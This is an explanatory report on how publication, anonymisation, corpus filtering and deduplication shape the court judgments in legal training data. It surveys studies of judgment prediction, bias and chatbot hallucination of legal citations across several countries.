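In the bathroom judgment, the names don't affect the legal result, but the wheelchair and the two dates do. If staff remove the wheelchair and the dates, readers of the public text learn that the homeowner set a deadline and that it was long enough, but not whether the builder had a week or two months, or why a short deadline was fair.

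The annotators in Erlangen anticipated this problem and included a special mark for details whose information the text needs to keep. An editor could then, for example, replace the two dates with "one week". Such editing requires understanding the legal argument, which is harder than spotting a name.

The Munich judgments each contained about 84 identifying passages, of which 23 or 24 were high-risk. The rest were details such as dates, firms and personal circumstances. According to FAU Erlangen-Nürnberg, masking the high-risk passages is enough to protect people in local-court judgments, but judgments from higher courts often need more masking. Appeal judgments, which are already overrepresented in the databases, may therefore lose more of their facts.

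Software can also remove too much. When Doan Dang and Werner applied a model trained on local-court judgments to higher-court ones, about 13% of the passages it marked did not exactly match any the annotators had marked, though some matched partially. Further training reduced the problem. But reviewers worried about privacy will look harder for a name left in than for a harmless fact taken out.

Invented details carry a different risk. The Erlangen software can replace names, addresses and dates with realistic substitutes, which read better than dots. If it shifted every date in the bathroom judgment by the same number of days, the deadline would still be one week. If it chose each date separately, the text might have the homeowner writing on 9 June and setting a deadline of 11 June. A model trained on that version could learn that a two-day deadline is long enough.

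Courts may have to remove more details in future because the legal test for anonymity depends on the available technology. *Anonymity at Risk?* (2023) tested whether language models could identify people in pseudonymised Swiss judgments. The models posed little risk at the time if the court had pseudonymised the judgment well, according to *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025). Models have become far more capable since then, and many can search the web for a matching news story. If courts respond by removing more details, later models will have less detailed judgments to learn from.

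### Judges' names and case numbers

Courts also hide details about themselves, such as judges' names and case numbers. These rarely matter legally to the outcome of a dispute, but researchers need them to compare judges and to link a judgment to its appeal.

Since March 2019, French law has forbidden anyone to reuse the names of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they work. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. The ban applies even if this is only the effect of the reuse and not its purpose, so a developer might hesitate to let a chatbot describe how a named French judge usually rules.

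Researchers can still study differences between judges when names are removed. *The Judge Variable* (2025), a study of almost 19,000 French rulings, replaced judges' names with pseudonyms, so researchers can tell when the same judge decided two cases without knowing who the judge is.

Some Chinese courts published judgments that hid the case number and listed judges and clerks only as "XXX" or "Chen XXX", according to Caixin Global's *Beijing Orders Courts to Stop Redacting Judicial Identities in Online Rulings* (2026). In January 2026, after public criticism, the Supreme People's Court ordered local courts to stop.

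Removing case numbers harms a collection more than removing names. Without the numbers, it is difficult to link a judgment to its appeal or recognise two copies of the same text, and researchers cannot use the number sequence to estimate how many judgments are missing. A dataset copied before the courts restore the numbers will still lack them.

### Tests on pseudonymised text

There is little direct evidence on how removing names and details from judgments affects language models. The cleanest test would be to give a model the same judgments with and without identifying details and compare its legal answers.

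Two experiments in *Pile of Law* (2022) address a closely related question. The first used about 500 paragraphs from US court opinions in which a party appears as "Jane Doe" or "Jane Roe". A model trained on legal text ranked "Jane Doe" about three points higher as the missing name than a standard model did. The legal model slightly favoured that name in general, but the difference remained after the researchers allowed for this.

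In the second experiment, a model learned to predict whether a paragraph from an immigration case should use a pseudonym, and scored about 80% on a measure that combines precision and recall. It was more likely to choose a pseudonym when a person's biography mentioned asylum or torture. These results suggest that a model can learn a court's privacy customs from published text. Neither experiment tested whether missing facts make a model's legal answers worse.

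Comparing original and anonymized judgments directly is difficult in Germany because the courts' original texts are confidential. The Erlangen researchers had to replace every marked passage with an invented one before they could use the judgments on computers outside a protected room. The Text Anonymization Benchmark would be easier to start with because it consists of European Court of Human Rights judgments with the identifying passages already marked. A researcher could mask only the names in one version, and the dates, jobs and health details as well in another, then ask a model the same legal questions about each. Comparing the answers would separate the effect of hiding who the parties are from the effect of hiding what happened to them.

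## What the large legal text collections contain

Builders of open training corpora mostly reuse collections of judgments that volunteers, universities or companies have already put together, rather than gathering judgments from court websites themselves. Their corpora therefore have the same gaps.

### American cases by the million

Two American projects supply much of the English-language case law in open corpora. The Caselaw Access Project has nearly 40 million pages of federal and state decisions, and Court Listener, run by a non-profit organisation, adds newer ones. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) describes an eight-terabyte corpus of text that anyone may reuse, which includes 6.7 million cases from the two projects.

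Court Listener covered 406 of 423 US jurisdictions in September 2019, with opinions going back to 1754, according to *VerbCL* (2021), a dataset of quotations drawn from it. The number of jurisdictions doesn't measure how many of each court's decisions the collection includes. Court Listener scrapes many of its cases from courts, so it probably has gaps where courts post little, just as the commercial databases have gaps for the First Circuit.

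*Pile of Law* covers more kinds of text, with 256 GB from 35 sources that include statutes, contracts, casebooks and court filings. It has millions of American court opinions but only a few thousand from Canada and the European Court of Human Rights. Court filings can record disputes that ended without a judgment, so they could fill some of the gaps left by published decisions. But according to Slaw's *Thursday Thinkpiece Legal Data and Information in Practice* (2022), court files contain too many complicated disputes involving rich people.

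Privacy rules affect which subjects the collections cover. *Pile of Law* notes that US agencies release pseudonymized decisions on veterans' benefits but keep immigration and Social Security disability applications private. A model could therefore learn much about veterans' claims but very little about Social Security disability claims, except those that reached federal court.

### A British collection for researchers only

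The Cambridge Law Corpus is much smaller. *The Cambridge Law Corpus* (Östling, Sargeant and colleagues, 2023) describes a first release of 258,146 cases from 53 courts, about 800 million tokens. That release left out the courts of Scotland and Northern Ireland. The version that Izzidien and colleagues used later was larger. CourtCorrect, a legal technology company, supplied the original files, so the corpus began with what that company had.

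Only researchers at universities and similar institutions can use the corpus, and a dean or equivalent must confirm that their project has ethical clearance. These restrictions protect the people in the judgments, since English courts mostly leave parties' names in. A company training a chatbot therefore has to find English case law elsewhere. When Östling and colleagues wrote, the National Archives prohibited bulk downloads from its database, and its licence did not allow computational analysis.

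Both case-law sources in the Common Pile, for example, are American, but the collection also includes the record of debates in the UK Parliament. A model trained on it therefore learns about judging largely from American court decisions, while most of what it learns about British law comes from parliamentary debates.

Östling and colleagues also list collections that span several countries. MultiLegalPile and LEXTREME have court decisions from the United States, Canada and Europe, and LeXFiles has legislation and case law from six countries. They add that Korean courts anonymise judgments as they write them, which made it easier for researchers to release a Korean corpus. Removing names slows the release of German judgments, but it also lets others share the text with less legal risk.

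### German decisions from an old copy

Open Legal Data is one of the most widely used sources of German decisions. Darji, Heckelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Segmentation and Processing of German Court Decisions from Open Legal Data*, prepared 251,038 decisions from the collection's copy dated 18 October 2022. They give no breakdown by court or year.

That copy lacked many decisions that were already online. If North Rhine-Westphalia's database grew at its present pace, it alone had about 180,000 decisions by then. Separate collections for six federal courts contain about 160,000 more, though some of these are from after 2022. Together that makes about 340,000 decisions, far more than the 251,038 in the copy, even without the other fifteen states.

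Darji and colleagues used software to split each text into the operative part (the order itself), the facts and the reasons. They found reasons in 95% of the decisions but a separate facts section in only 65%. Many of the decisions without a facts section are probably orders made without a hearing, in which the court may describe the facts within its reasons. In 4.5% of all the decisions they found only the operative part, so a model can learn from these that a claim failed but not why. They checked 384 decisions by hand and found 97.4% correctly split. However, they counted a split as correct if the sections did not overlap, so the check may not reveal a facts section that the software missed.

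The same source dominates the court text in a much larger corpus. Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025), in *The German Commons*, assembled 154.56 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, of which 1.94% is legal:

| Legal text in the German Commons | Tokens after filtering | Share of legal text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open Legal Data | 1,916 million | 64% |
| Separate federal-court collections | 874 million | 29% |
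| European Union legislation | 201 million | 7% |
| German federal statutes | 1 million | 0.03% |

Gienapp and colleagues looked for the newest versions available up to August 2025. But their Open Legal Data portion started with about 251,000 documents, almost exactly the size of the 2022 copy. If they used that copy, the legal section has hardly any lower-court decisions from the three years before the corpus appeared.

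Federal courts supply at least 31% of the court text, and more if Open Legal Data also includes their decisions. The Federal Patent Court provides nearly four times as much text as the Federal Labour Court, although employment law affects far more people than patent law.

### What the filters take out

The quality filters removed more than 99% of the statutes' 114 million tokens. Gienapp and colleagues don't explain the loss. Their software discards documents with too much repetition or too many words of 15 letters or more, among other reasons, and German statutes are full of repeated phrases and long compound nouns. About half of the documents survived, but they average around 300 tokens, compared with about 16,000 before filtering, so the long codes that lawyers use every day are probably gone.

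This matters in a country where legal reasoning starts from legislation. A model can still learn a provision from judgments that quote it, but judgments mostly quote provisions that people litigate.

Gienapp and colleagues also removed duplicates. Where two paragraphs shared at least 80% of their 20-word sequences, the software kept only one. The Federal Constitutional Court's collection still had 82% of its original text after the quality filters, but only 49% after the removal of duplicates. Much of this loss may be harmless, because other sources in the corpus probably include the same decisions. But courts also repeat paragraphs on purpose, to state a settled rule in the same words, and removing duplicates can delete these repetitions too.

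Suppose courts published all 1,000 rulings on whether a homeowner's text message counts as notice to the builder. In 900 of them, the judge accepts the message using the same stock paragraph. In the other 100, the judge rejects it and explains why in new wording. Software that removes duplicate paragraphs would keep one paragraph accepting a text message and 100 rejecting it. Most of the facts and orders in the 900 rulings would remain, so a model could still learn the usual outcome from them, but the clearest evidence of it would be gone. The remaining statements of the law would be skewed toward rejection even though the courts had published every ruling.

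Kandpal and colleagues removed duplicates only when whole documents matched almost completely, which leaves more standard paragraphs intact. They also dropped very short documents and used software to detect toxic language. Filtering removed 183,715 documents from the Caselaw Access Project's portion. These were 2.7% of its documents but only about 1% of its text, so they were shorter than average. The published figures don't show which filter removed them.

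The toxicity filter is a particular risk for case law because it was trained on online comments. *Pile of Law* points out that judges often quote abusive words from the evidence in full, for instance in discrimination cases. A filter may therefore mistake a ruling about harassment for harassment. The same applies to word-list filters, such as the one used for the web corpus C4.

### How much of a model's training text is case law

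Kandpal and colleagues published the exact mixture they used to train Comma, a small general-purpose model. Case law made up 19.4 billion of its first trillion training tokens, or 1.94%. The legal share of the German Commons happens to be the same, but that figure also includes legislation.

Case law made up 4.2% of the filtered text, but its share of the training data fell because of how the researchers weighted their sources. They trained a small test model on each of the larger sources and measured how well it answered questions about general knowledge and common sense. Sources whose models scored well, and small sources that the researchers assumed to be good, could appear up to six times in the training data. Case law appeared once. This weighting is reasonable for a general model, but it did not take into account whether a source showed how often claims succeed.

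Comma's training ended with a shorter phase on 37.5 billion tokens from sources that the researchers considered high-quality. These sources did not include the case-law collection, the parliamentary debates or the government publications. Legal content could still come from web pages, Wikipedia, Stack Exchange (a network of question-and-answer sites), and a set of exercises in which the model chooses the correct statement of what an American case decided.

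The leading commercial models are much larger, and their developers don't publish comparable figures. These developers may have paid for access to legal databases, or given judgments much more weight than Kandpal and colleagues did. Outsiders can't tell whether case law makes up a tenth of a percent or several percent of a chatbot's training text, or which courts it comes from.

Even open corpora can make it hard to tell what share of their text is court decisions. *Common Corpus* (2025) sorts about two trillion tokens into six collections, and one of them, Open Government, covers much more than court decisions. Earlier datasets also grouped legal and political text together. Gienapp and colleagues separate the two because, they argue, legal text has its own writing style.

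Licences also affect the mix of texts. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025) excludes text whose licence requires people to share adapted versions on the same terms, which rules out Wikipedia. Kandpal and colleagues describe the resulting collection as almost exclusively government documents. Court decisions are exempt from copyright in Germany, but the commentaries that explain them are mostly commercial books. An openly licensed German corpus will therefore contain judgments but little of the commentary that lawyers use to recognise unusual ones.

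### Other writing about law

If judgments are only about 2% of the training text, other writing can strongly influence what a model learns about law. The German Commons has 24 times as much news as legal text, so if about 4% of the news concerned courts or legal disputes, that coverage would equal the entire legal section in size. Most of the news is old because it comes from archives of out-of-copyright newspapers, the largest of which covers 1671 to 1994. A model trained on this corpus could learn about divorce or tenancy from articles that describe rules the legislature has since replaced.

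Stack Exchange provided almost seven times as many tokens for Comma's main training phase as case law did. Most of its sites cover computing and other technical subjects, but one covers law. That site could influence answers to ordinary people more than its size suggests, because a model continues text the way similar passages continued in training, and a homeowner who types "my builder is threatening to sue me" writes more like a forum user than a judge. Fine-tuning changes this, but developers often fine-tune on questions and answers too.

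Forum posts have their own selection effect, since people seldom post about a bill they paid without complaint. But people also describe settlements and unanswered claims, so the posts may correct some of the skew in published decisions. Nobody can work out the net effect from the size of the sources alone.

### Which biases come from missing judgments

*Bias in Legal Data for Generative AI* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) surveys the types of bias in legal data, where they come from and how they might affect AI tools that generate legal text. Sargeant and Magnusson, who both worked on the Cambridge Law Corpus, argue that the legal and ethical implications of using case law for such tools need more critical examination.

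Only some biases in case law concern which judgments a collection includes. *Identifying biases in legal data* (2021) uses the term representation bias for data in which certain social groups appear too often or too rarely. Selective publication can cause this, as it does for American prisoners and people without lawyers. A dataset builder's choice of courts, licences and filters can also cause it.

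The 2021 paper also covers disparities in the decisions themselves, such as different sentences for different groups. Publishing more decisions would not remove these disparities or the discrimination in old rulings that applied openly discriminatory laws. If judges punish one group more harshly for the same crime, a collection of every judgment would record this more accurately. *Pile of Law* deliberately includes the old discriminatory rulings, partly because nobody can understand the civil rights cases without them.

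Biased judging and selective publication can look identical in a dataset. Suppose men and women receive the same sentences for the same offence, but courts mostly publish the harsh sentences for men and the lenient ones for women. The published judgments would make it look as if judges treat men more severely. *Identifying biases in legal data* proposes comparing recorded decisions with those of a simulated "fair" judge. That comparison would find a gap in this example, but researchers could not tell whether the judges or the publication process had caused it without knowing which judgments were missing.

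## What experiments with judgment prediction show

Legal judgment prediction means predicting a case's outcome from a text describing it. Researchers usually train models for this on published judgments, so their experiments help show what a model learns from such text.

### Facts written after the decision

Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, reviewed 171 papers from 2014 to August 2023. Only 12 of the papers used information that was available before the court decided, and their accuracy ranged from 56% to 79%. Some of the others reported accuracy of 98% or 99%.

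Most of the other experiments gave the model the "facts" section of a judgment and asked for the outcome of that same judgment. A judge writes this section after hearing the evidence. It contains the judge's findings on disputed events and leaves out whatever doesn't matter under the rules the judge applied. In the bathroom dispute, the homeowner might tell a chatbot that she complained for months. If she loses, the judgment may record only that she sent one text message and hired another builder a week later, so a model given the judgment's version already has part of the ruling.

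Medvedeva and other colleagues measured the effect in 2021 with cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Their best model had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.92 on facts taken from final judgments, but only 0.64 on summaries that the court had published soon after receiving each complaint. High scores on published judgments are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would advise somebody whose dispute has just begun. Medvedeva and McBride mention a website where people can enter their own claims and get predictions for Italian or Bulgarian tax cases, although its developers never trained or tested the system on such input.

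Published text is selected twice, because courts choose which decisions to release and judges choose which facts to write down. Medvedeva and McBride focus on the choice of facts and mention the choice of decisions only briefly.

### Giveaway phrases in employment judgments

The early summaries in the human rights experiment revealed less about the result, but they may also have lacked relevant facts, and either could explain the drop in the score. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) kept the judgments and removed the phrases that reveal the result. Shortcut learning means that a model scores well by using a cue unrelated to its intended task.

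One study used 13,253 judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages. The judgments come from the Cambridge Law Corpus and cover 33,158 claims, of which claimants won 39.5% and lost 48.8%. The rest ended in some other way, such as an order to submit more evidence. The models received a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts, about 80 tokens long. A language model had written the summaries under instructions to leave out the outcome. Another model, DeepSeek, extracted the outcomes of the training claims from the judgments, and a human expert did the same for the 1,128 test claims.

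The researchers scored the models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for wins, losses and other outcomes. A model that always answered "loss" would get about 22 out of 100. The best of the trained models reached about 62, while two legal experts who read the same short texts managed about 51. DeepSeek, which was not trained on the claims, scored 47 without examples and 54 with five.

The experts had marked 26% of the test claims as containing a hint about the outcome, and nearly all the trained models did better on those claims. To find out which hints mattered, Watson and colleagues examined a simple model that predicts outcomes from 5,000 common three-word phrases. DeepSeek flagged 200 of the phrases as giveaways, among them "claimant failed to" and "sought to amend". The researchers then ran the model with and without them:

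| Version of the model | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Trained and tested on all 5,000 phrases | 62.27 |
| Trained on all phrases, tested without the 200 giveaways | 60.85 |
| Trained and tested without the 200 giveaways | 61.62 |
| Trained on the 200 giveaways only | 56.07 |

Predictions based only on the giveaway phrases beat the human experts', yet the model lost less than one point when it was trained without them. Watson and colleagues conclude that models use shortcuts when they can, but that researchers can still learn from published judgments if they check them for such phrases.

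The list of giveaways is rough, though. A law professor and a doctoral candidate checked a sample of 30 phrases, and the professor agreed with DeepSeek on only 53% of them. One flagged phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", is part of the usual name of a claim for unpaid wages. It pointed towards a win, perhaps because such claims often succeed, which a lawyer would know before the hearing. The score of 56.07 may therefore partly reflect legitimate knowledge about types of claim, and the score of 61.62 may partly reflect giveaways that DeepSeek missed.

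The experiment also can't reveal a skew in outcomes, because the test claims come from the same collection as the training claims. Suppose claimants win 80% of the wage claims in published judgments but only 50% of all wage claims that tribunals decide. A model that had learned the 80% rate would look accurate on the test but would mislead an employee who asked about her chances. The same problem affects every study that takes its training and test cases from one published collection.

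### One changed detail in a Chinese criminal case

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, tested 16 language models without training them further. They took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and wrote versions of each that differed in a single detail, such as the defendant's gender, the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial. The 65 details had 161 possible values in total, which produced 177,100 texts. They asked each model to act as a judge and give a prison sentence. None of the details should affect the sentence, and the researchers left out crimes for which a detail could legally matter, as the defendant's occupation could in a bribery case.

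Even at the setting that makes a model's answers least random, changing a detail changed the predicted sentence for more than 15% of the judgments on average, and 14 of 15 models reacted to more details than chance would explain. The predicted sentences were on average more than five years away from the real ones and mostly too harsh. Models that came closer to the real sentences tended to show more bias. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model that learns how judges really sentence also learns their inequities.

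The level of the court was among the details that influenced the models most often. Serious crimes usually go to higher courts, so judgments from those courts contain longer sentences. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 gave sentences about 7% longer for the same crime when the text named a high court instead of a primary court. If the model learned this from judgments, it lengthened sentences because of how courts divide up cases.

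Several other biases match what earlier research found in real courts. When rural household registration affected a defendant's sentence, it usually made it longer. Women usually got shorter sentences than men, although the same DeepSeek model gave them sentences about 7% longer. But the models also reacted to people's sexual orientation, which Chinese judgments seldom mention, so some of the bias must come from other text.

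The judgments that Hu and colleagues used were a selected group, because Chinese courts published fewer decisions, and less consistently, before the disclosure rules of 2014. They therefore repeated the analysis without the cases filed before 1 January of that year. The 15 models then reacted to an average of 25 of the 65 details, compared with 26 in a similar analysis of all the cases. Each analysis involved 96 comparisons per model, about ten of which would be significant by chance alone.

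The rerun shows that the older cases did not create the biases. It provides almost no evidence of how missing judgments affected the models, because leaving out cases changes only the questions the models are asked. Both analyses used the same models, already trained on whatever text their developers had collected. Even after 2014, the official website lacked many criminal cases.

Most of the 16 models were small or medium-sized, and developers have since released far more capable ones. Within the group, newer and larger models were no less biased than the others.

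### Words that go with dismissal in Switzerland

Wehnert, Ertas and De Luca (2024), in *Analyzing Bias in Swiss Federal Supreme Court Judgments*, looked for bias in the text of the judgments before training a model on it. Their dataset has 85,274 cases from Switzerland's highest court, in German, French and Italian. The court had dismissed 76% of the training cases. The researchers translated a list of 70 English terms that experts advise against using for people and added related forms. They then tested whether each word appeared in dismissed cases more or less often than expected from the 76% dismissal rate.

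The French word for "victim" was slightly overrepresented in dismissed cases, which contained 79.7% of its 3,928 occurrences, and the German word had almost the same share. "Hausfrau" (housewife) was underrepresented, with only 56% of its 144 occurrences in dismissed cases. The researchers counted words rather than cases, so a judgment that repeats a word can count several times. This makes the gap of three or four points for "victim" less certain than their test implies.

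They then trained a language model to predict the outcomes and examined which words contributed most to its answers. The words for "victim" pushed it towards dismissal, even in cases the court had allowed. Wehnert and colleagues call this a language artefact, not social bias, since "victim" is a neutral word in a judgment. The word may just indicate criminal appeals, and "housewife" disability insurance disputes, which each have their own success rate. Translation also caused problems, because "entitled" can be an insult in English, while the German "berechtigt" usually just means that somebody has a right to something.

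The training gives clearer evidence of how a base rate enters a model. The model tended to answer "dismissal" for everything, even after the researchers gave the rarer outcome extra weight. They trained several versions and picked one with more balanced answers. That version was right in 81% of the test cases, which is also the share that the court had dismissed. The model learned its base rate from disputes that reached the country's top court, so that rate would be a poor guide to how an ordinary Swiss lawsuit ends.

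### The same model trained on different sets

The most direct experiment would be to train one model on published decisions and an identical model on a fuller set that includes unpublished ones. Nobody appears to have done this. Existing studies show that models learn patterns in published text, but do not measure the effect of leaving out unpublished judgments. A few researchers have at least trained the same model on different parts of the published record.

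The closest attempt is *NyayaAnumana and INLegalLlama* (2024), which describes a collection of Indian court decisions. The researchers downloaded 2.28 million documents from Indian Kanoon, a legal search engine, and removed those with no clear outcome or fewer than 50 words. They then built four training sets, each containing a wider range of courts than the last:

| Courts in the training set | Cases | Appeals fully accepted | Appeals partly accepted |
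| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supreme Court | 26,823 | 42% | 17.2% |
| Also the High Courts | 340,972 | 54% | 1.4% |
| Also tribunals | 455,514 | 57% | 1.0% |
| Also district courts and daily orders | 493,726 | 57% | 0.9% |

About one appeal in six succeeds in part in the set with only Supreme Court cases, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in the widest set. Some of this gap may come from the labelling. Software labelled the outcomes by searching for words such as "allowed" and "dismissed" near the end of each text, and it counted a judgment as partly accepted if the court had decided several appeals together and allowed only some. Still, the choice of courts clearly changes the base rates that a model can learn.

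The effect of the choice on the models' performance is harder to tell. The researchers found that training on High Court cases gave the best results, probably because those courts supply so much of the data. A model trained on all the courts had an F1 score of 89 on recent High Court cases, 86 on Supreme Court cases and 83 on tribunal cases. The researchers credit both the variety of the courts and the number of cases, but each set that covered more courts also had more cases, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The models also took the text of the judgments as input, so Medvedeva and McBride's objection applies here too. All the decisions, from every court, were already public.

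*An Empirical Study on Cross-X Transfer for Legal Judgment Prediction* (Niklaus, Stürmer and Chalkidis, 2022) divided the Swiss dataset by area of law, trained the same multilingual model on one area at a time, and tested each version on all areas. The version trained only on criminal cases had a macro-F1 of 84.5 on criminal cases but 40.8 on public-law cases, which is lower than the score of about 44 from always answering "dismissal". A version trained on all areas scored 84.4 on criminal cases and 58.0 on public-law cases.

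Niklaus and colleagues also divided the cases by region. In five of the eight regions, a model trained on another region's cases did slightly better than one trained on the region's own, and a model trained on all regions always did best. Adding machine-translated judgments of the Indian Supreme Court to the training data raised the average score from 71.3 to 72.0, although a model trained on the Indian cases alone scored only 49.3. They think the Indian cases helped mainly because they added training data, not because the two legal systems are alike.

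These results suggest that a model does badly in a field of law that its training data leaves out. Disputes such as evictions and small building claims are likely to be affected, because they rarely produce a published text. A model trained without any criminal cases makes obvious mistakes about them. Mistakes may be harder to notice when the training data includes only a field's unusual rulings, because the model may be confidently wrong about ordinary ones.

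The mix of judges in a collection can matter as well. For *The Judge Variable*, the French legal scholar Zambrano trained models on appeal rulings about where children should live after their parents separate, some on a single judge's rulings and others on the rulings of many judges. The best single-judge model had an F1 score of 92.85, while the general model had 82.63 even though it learned from 20 to 100 times as many rulings. The single-judge models did not work well for other judges. The 92.85 is the best result, not a typical one, and a judge who nearly always decides the same way is easy to predict. But if judges differ this much, a collection with many rulings by some judges and few by others will give a model a distorted picture of how custody disputes usually end.

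Zambrano took the rulings from JURICA, a subscription database, and warns that it may be incomplete and that some of his training sets had missing data. He found unbroken sequences of rulings over time for most judges and concludes that the gaps are probably not systematic. His check can detect a month with no rulings, but it would not detect that a court was releasing only a third of its rulings every month, however it chose them.

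## What tests of general chatbots show

People with a legal problem are more likely to ask a general chatbot than a model built to predict judgments. Outsiders can't see which courts' decisions a leading chatbot was trained on, but researchers can ask it about many courts and places and count its mistakes. They usually report a hallucination rate, the share of answers that present something false as fact, such as an invented case or a misstated statute.

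### American courts, from the Supreme Court down

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of this kind. They drew 5,000 decisions from each level of the US federal courts and asked four 2023 models more than 800,000 questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. The fourteen tasks ranged in difficulty from identifying whether a case existed or which court decided it to stating what principle it established.

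For nine tasks, the researchers checked the answers against databases. For the other five, they asked each question twice and had GPT-4 look for contradictions, because two contradictory answers can't both be right. This method misses any mistake that a model repeats, so the error rates for those tasks are minimums.

On the tasks with checkable answers, GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. The rate was lowest for the Supreme Court, higher for the appeals courts and highest for the trial courts. Among Supreme Court cases, it fell sharply for the most-cited tenth. GPT-4's results on four of the tasks show that the order of the courts depends on the question:

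| Question about a case | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | Trial courts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| What is its citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| What is its central holding? (minimum) | 60% | 83% | 77% |

The 0% partly reflects the wording of the question, which included the case's citation. Only Supreme Court decisions appear in the series called *U.S. Reports*, whereas a citation to an appeals decision leaves 13 courts to choose from, and one to a trial court decision leaves 94. This task therefore exaggerates the gap between the levels. The order is reversed in the question about citations, perhaps because GPT-4 more often answered that it didn't know an obscure case. The researchers didn't count such answers as hallucinations, although they report that these answers were generally rare. The rates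 for central holdings come from only 100 cases per level.

Among the appeals courts, the models did best on the Ninth, Second, Third and First Circuits. They did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which surprised the researchers because lawyers generally consider it the most influential. Publication rates don't explain this order. The models did well on the First Circuit even though, by McAlister's count, the commercial databases had barely half of its merits decisions. They did worse on the D.C. Circuit than on the Fourth, even though the D.C. Circuit makes a far larger share of its decisions binding.

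The test was also poorly suited to finding an effect of publication, because Dahl and colleagues sampled only decisions from the main printed law reports, not the non-binding decisions that end most federal appeals.

### Newer models and web search

*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models, including several from 2025, without web search. It turned 1,000 US court opinions into research questions and asked the models for the cases that the court had cited. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100. The test is harsh, since a lawyer could properly cite other cases. But for 20 of the 21 models, more than 94% of the low-scoring answers on three of the tasks named a specific case or citation instead of declining to answer. SaulLM, a model specialised in law, scored 3.8, so extra legal training text did not solve the problem.

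Models do better when they can choose which cases to cite. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) had eight successive default versions of ChatGPT draft the same 92 legal documents, and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 versions were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

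The GPT-4o versions also cited much less famous cases. The typical case GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 later citations, compared with as few as 105 for the GPT-4o versions. Knowledge of lesser-known cases therefore seems to have improved considerably between those models. But the check caught only invented cases and mismatched names, so it counted a real case cited for the wrong point as correct.

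Searching for documents before answering reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study in which commercial legal research tools that search this way still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. It also cites the 58% rate that Dahl and colleagues found for general models. These figures come from different studies, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of search.

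Liu and colleagues made a more direct comparison by planting errors in excerpts from legal briefs and asking models to find them. GPT-5 found 58% of the errors without tools and 84% when it could search the web and legal databases, but about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms.

Some false alarms came from gaps in the published record. The test included 132 genuine citations that did not turn up in a search of Court Listener, the free database of US opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false and GPT-5 flagged 25%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the others through other sources and left 33 undecided. This is the clearest evidence in these tests that missing judgments change a model's answers, although the gap was in the database the model searched and not in its training text. A person without a lawyer who checks a brief this way could delete a genuine citation.

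Liu and colleagues contrast the United States with Canada, where one free database has nearly all court judgments since 2001. A Canadian tribunal could reasonably say that checking a case takes only a simple search.

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison between levels of court with a current chatbot that can search the web. Search should narrow the gap only for courts that post their decisions.

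### The same problems in three cities

Comparing places is harder than comparing courts because laws differ from place to place. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by asking about the same everyday problems in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They took 100 posts from a legal advice forum on Reddit, 25 each on housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic. They shortened each post to a sentence or two and a question, and removed words that revealed where it came from, such as "DMV", the American office for driving licences.

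The researchers gave the problems to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in late 2024. For each problem, the models had to give an answer, cite the exact provision that supported it, and summarise that provision. Two of the researchers, both qualified lawyers, looked up the provisions for all 900 answers and compared them with the summaries.

An error counted as minor if the summary was right in most essential respects. For example, one answer gave the correct deadline for a landlord in California to return a deposit, 21 days, but cited the wrong subsection. An answer about what happens to a criminal case in Sydney if the defendant flees had a major error. According to the answer, the court could issue a warrant, but the section it cited deals with offenders who challenge the loss of their parole.

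| Place | Answers with any error | Answers with a major error | Different laws cited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% | 37 |
| London | 55% | 37% | 78 |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% | 62 |

The differences between the places are statistically significant. These rates include 86 answers that no written law applied, none of which counted as errors. Without them, the rates rise to 50%, 61% and 68%, and the order of the places stays the same.

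The Sydney answers suggest that the size of a jurisdiction affects how often models make errors. When the models cited the Fair Work Act, which applies across Australia, 39% of the answers had an error. When they cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales, all 32 answers had one. New South Wales has about 8 million people and California has 39 million, so probably many more people write online about Californian law. Curran and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation but did not test it.

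Los Angeles may have had other advantages. California law is concentrated in a few large codes, which may make it easier to name the right one. The forum is also largely American, and the models may have been trained on the original posts and their replies.

Missing judgments can't directly cause most of this gap, because about 88% of the answers cited legislation, which is public in all three places, and only 1.4% cited a case. Judgments may still matter indirectly because they quote and explain statutes, so a model has fewer chances to learn what the statutes say in places whose courts release few judgments.

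Curran and colleagues also found that inconsistent answers may be a warning sign of error. They put each question to each model ten times and evaluated the most common answer. The more often a model repeated this answer word for word, the less likely the answer was to be wrong. The rank correlation was −0.89 for all errors and −0.94 for major ones, where −1 would mean that the error rate fell with each increase in repetition. These figures appear to be based on the average error rates of ten groups of answers, so they probably overstate how well repetition predicts whether a single answer is right.

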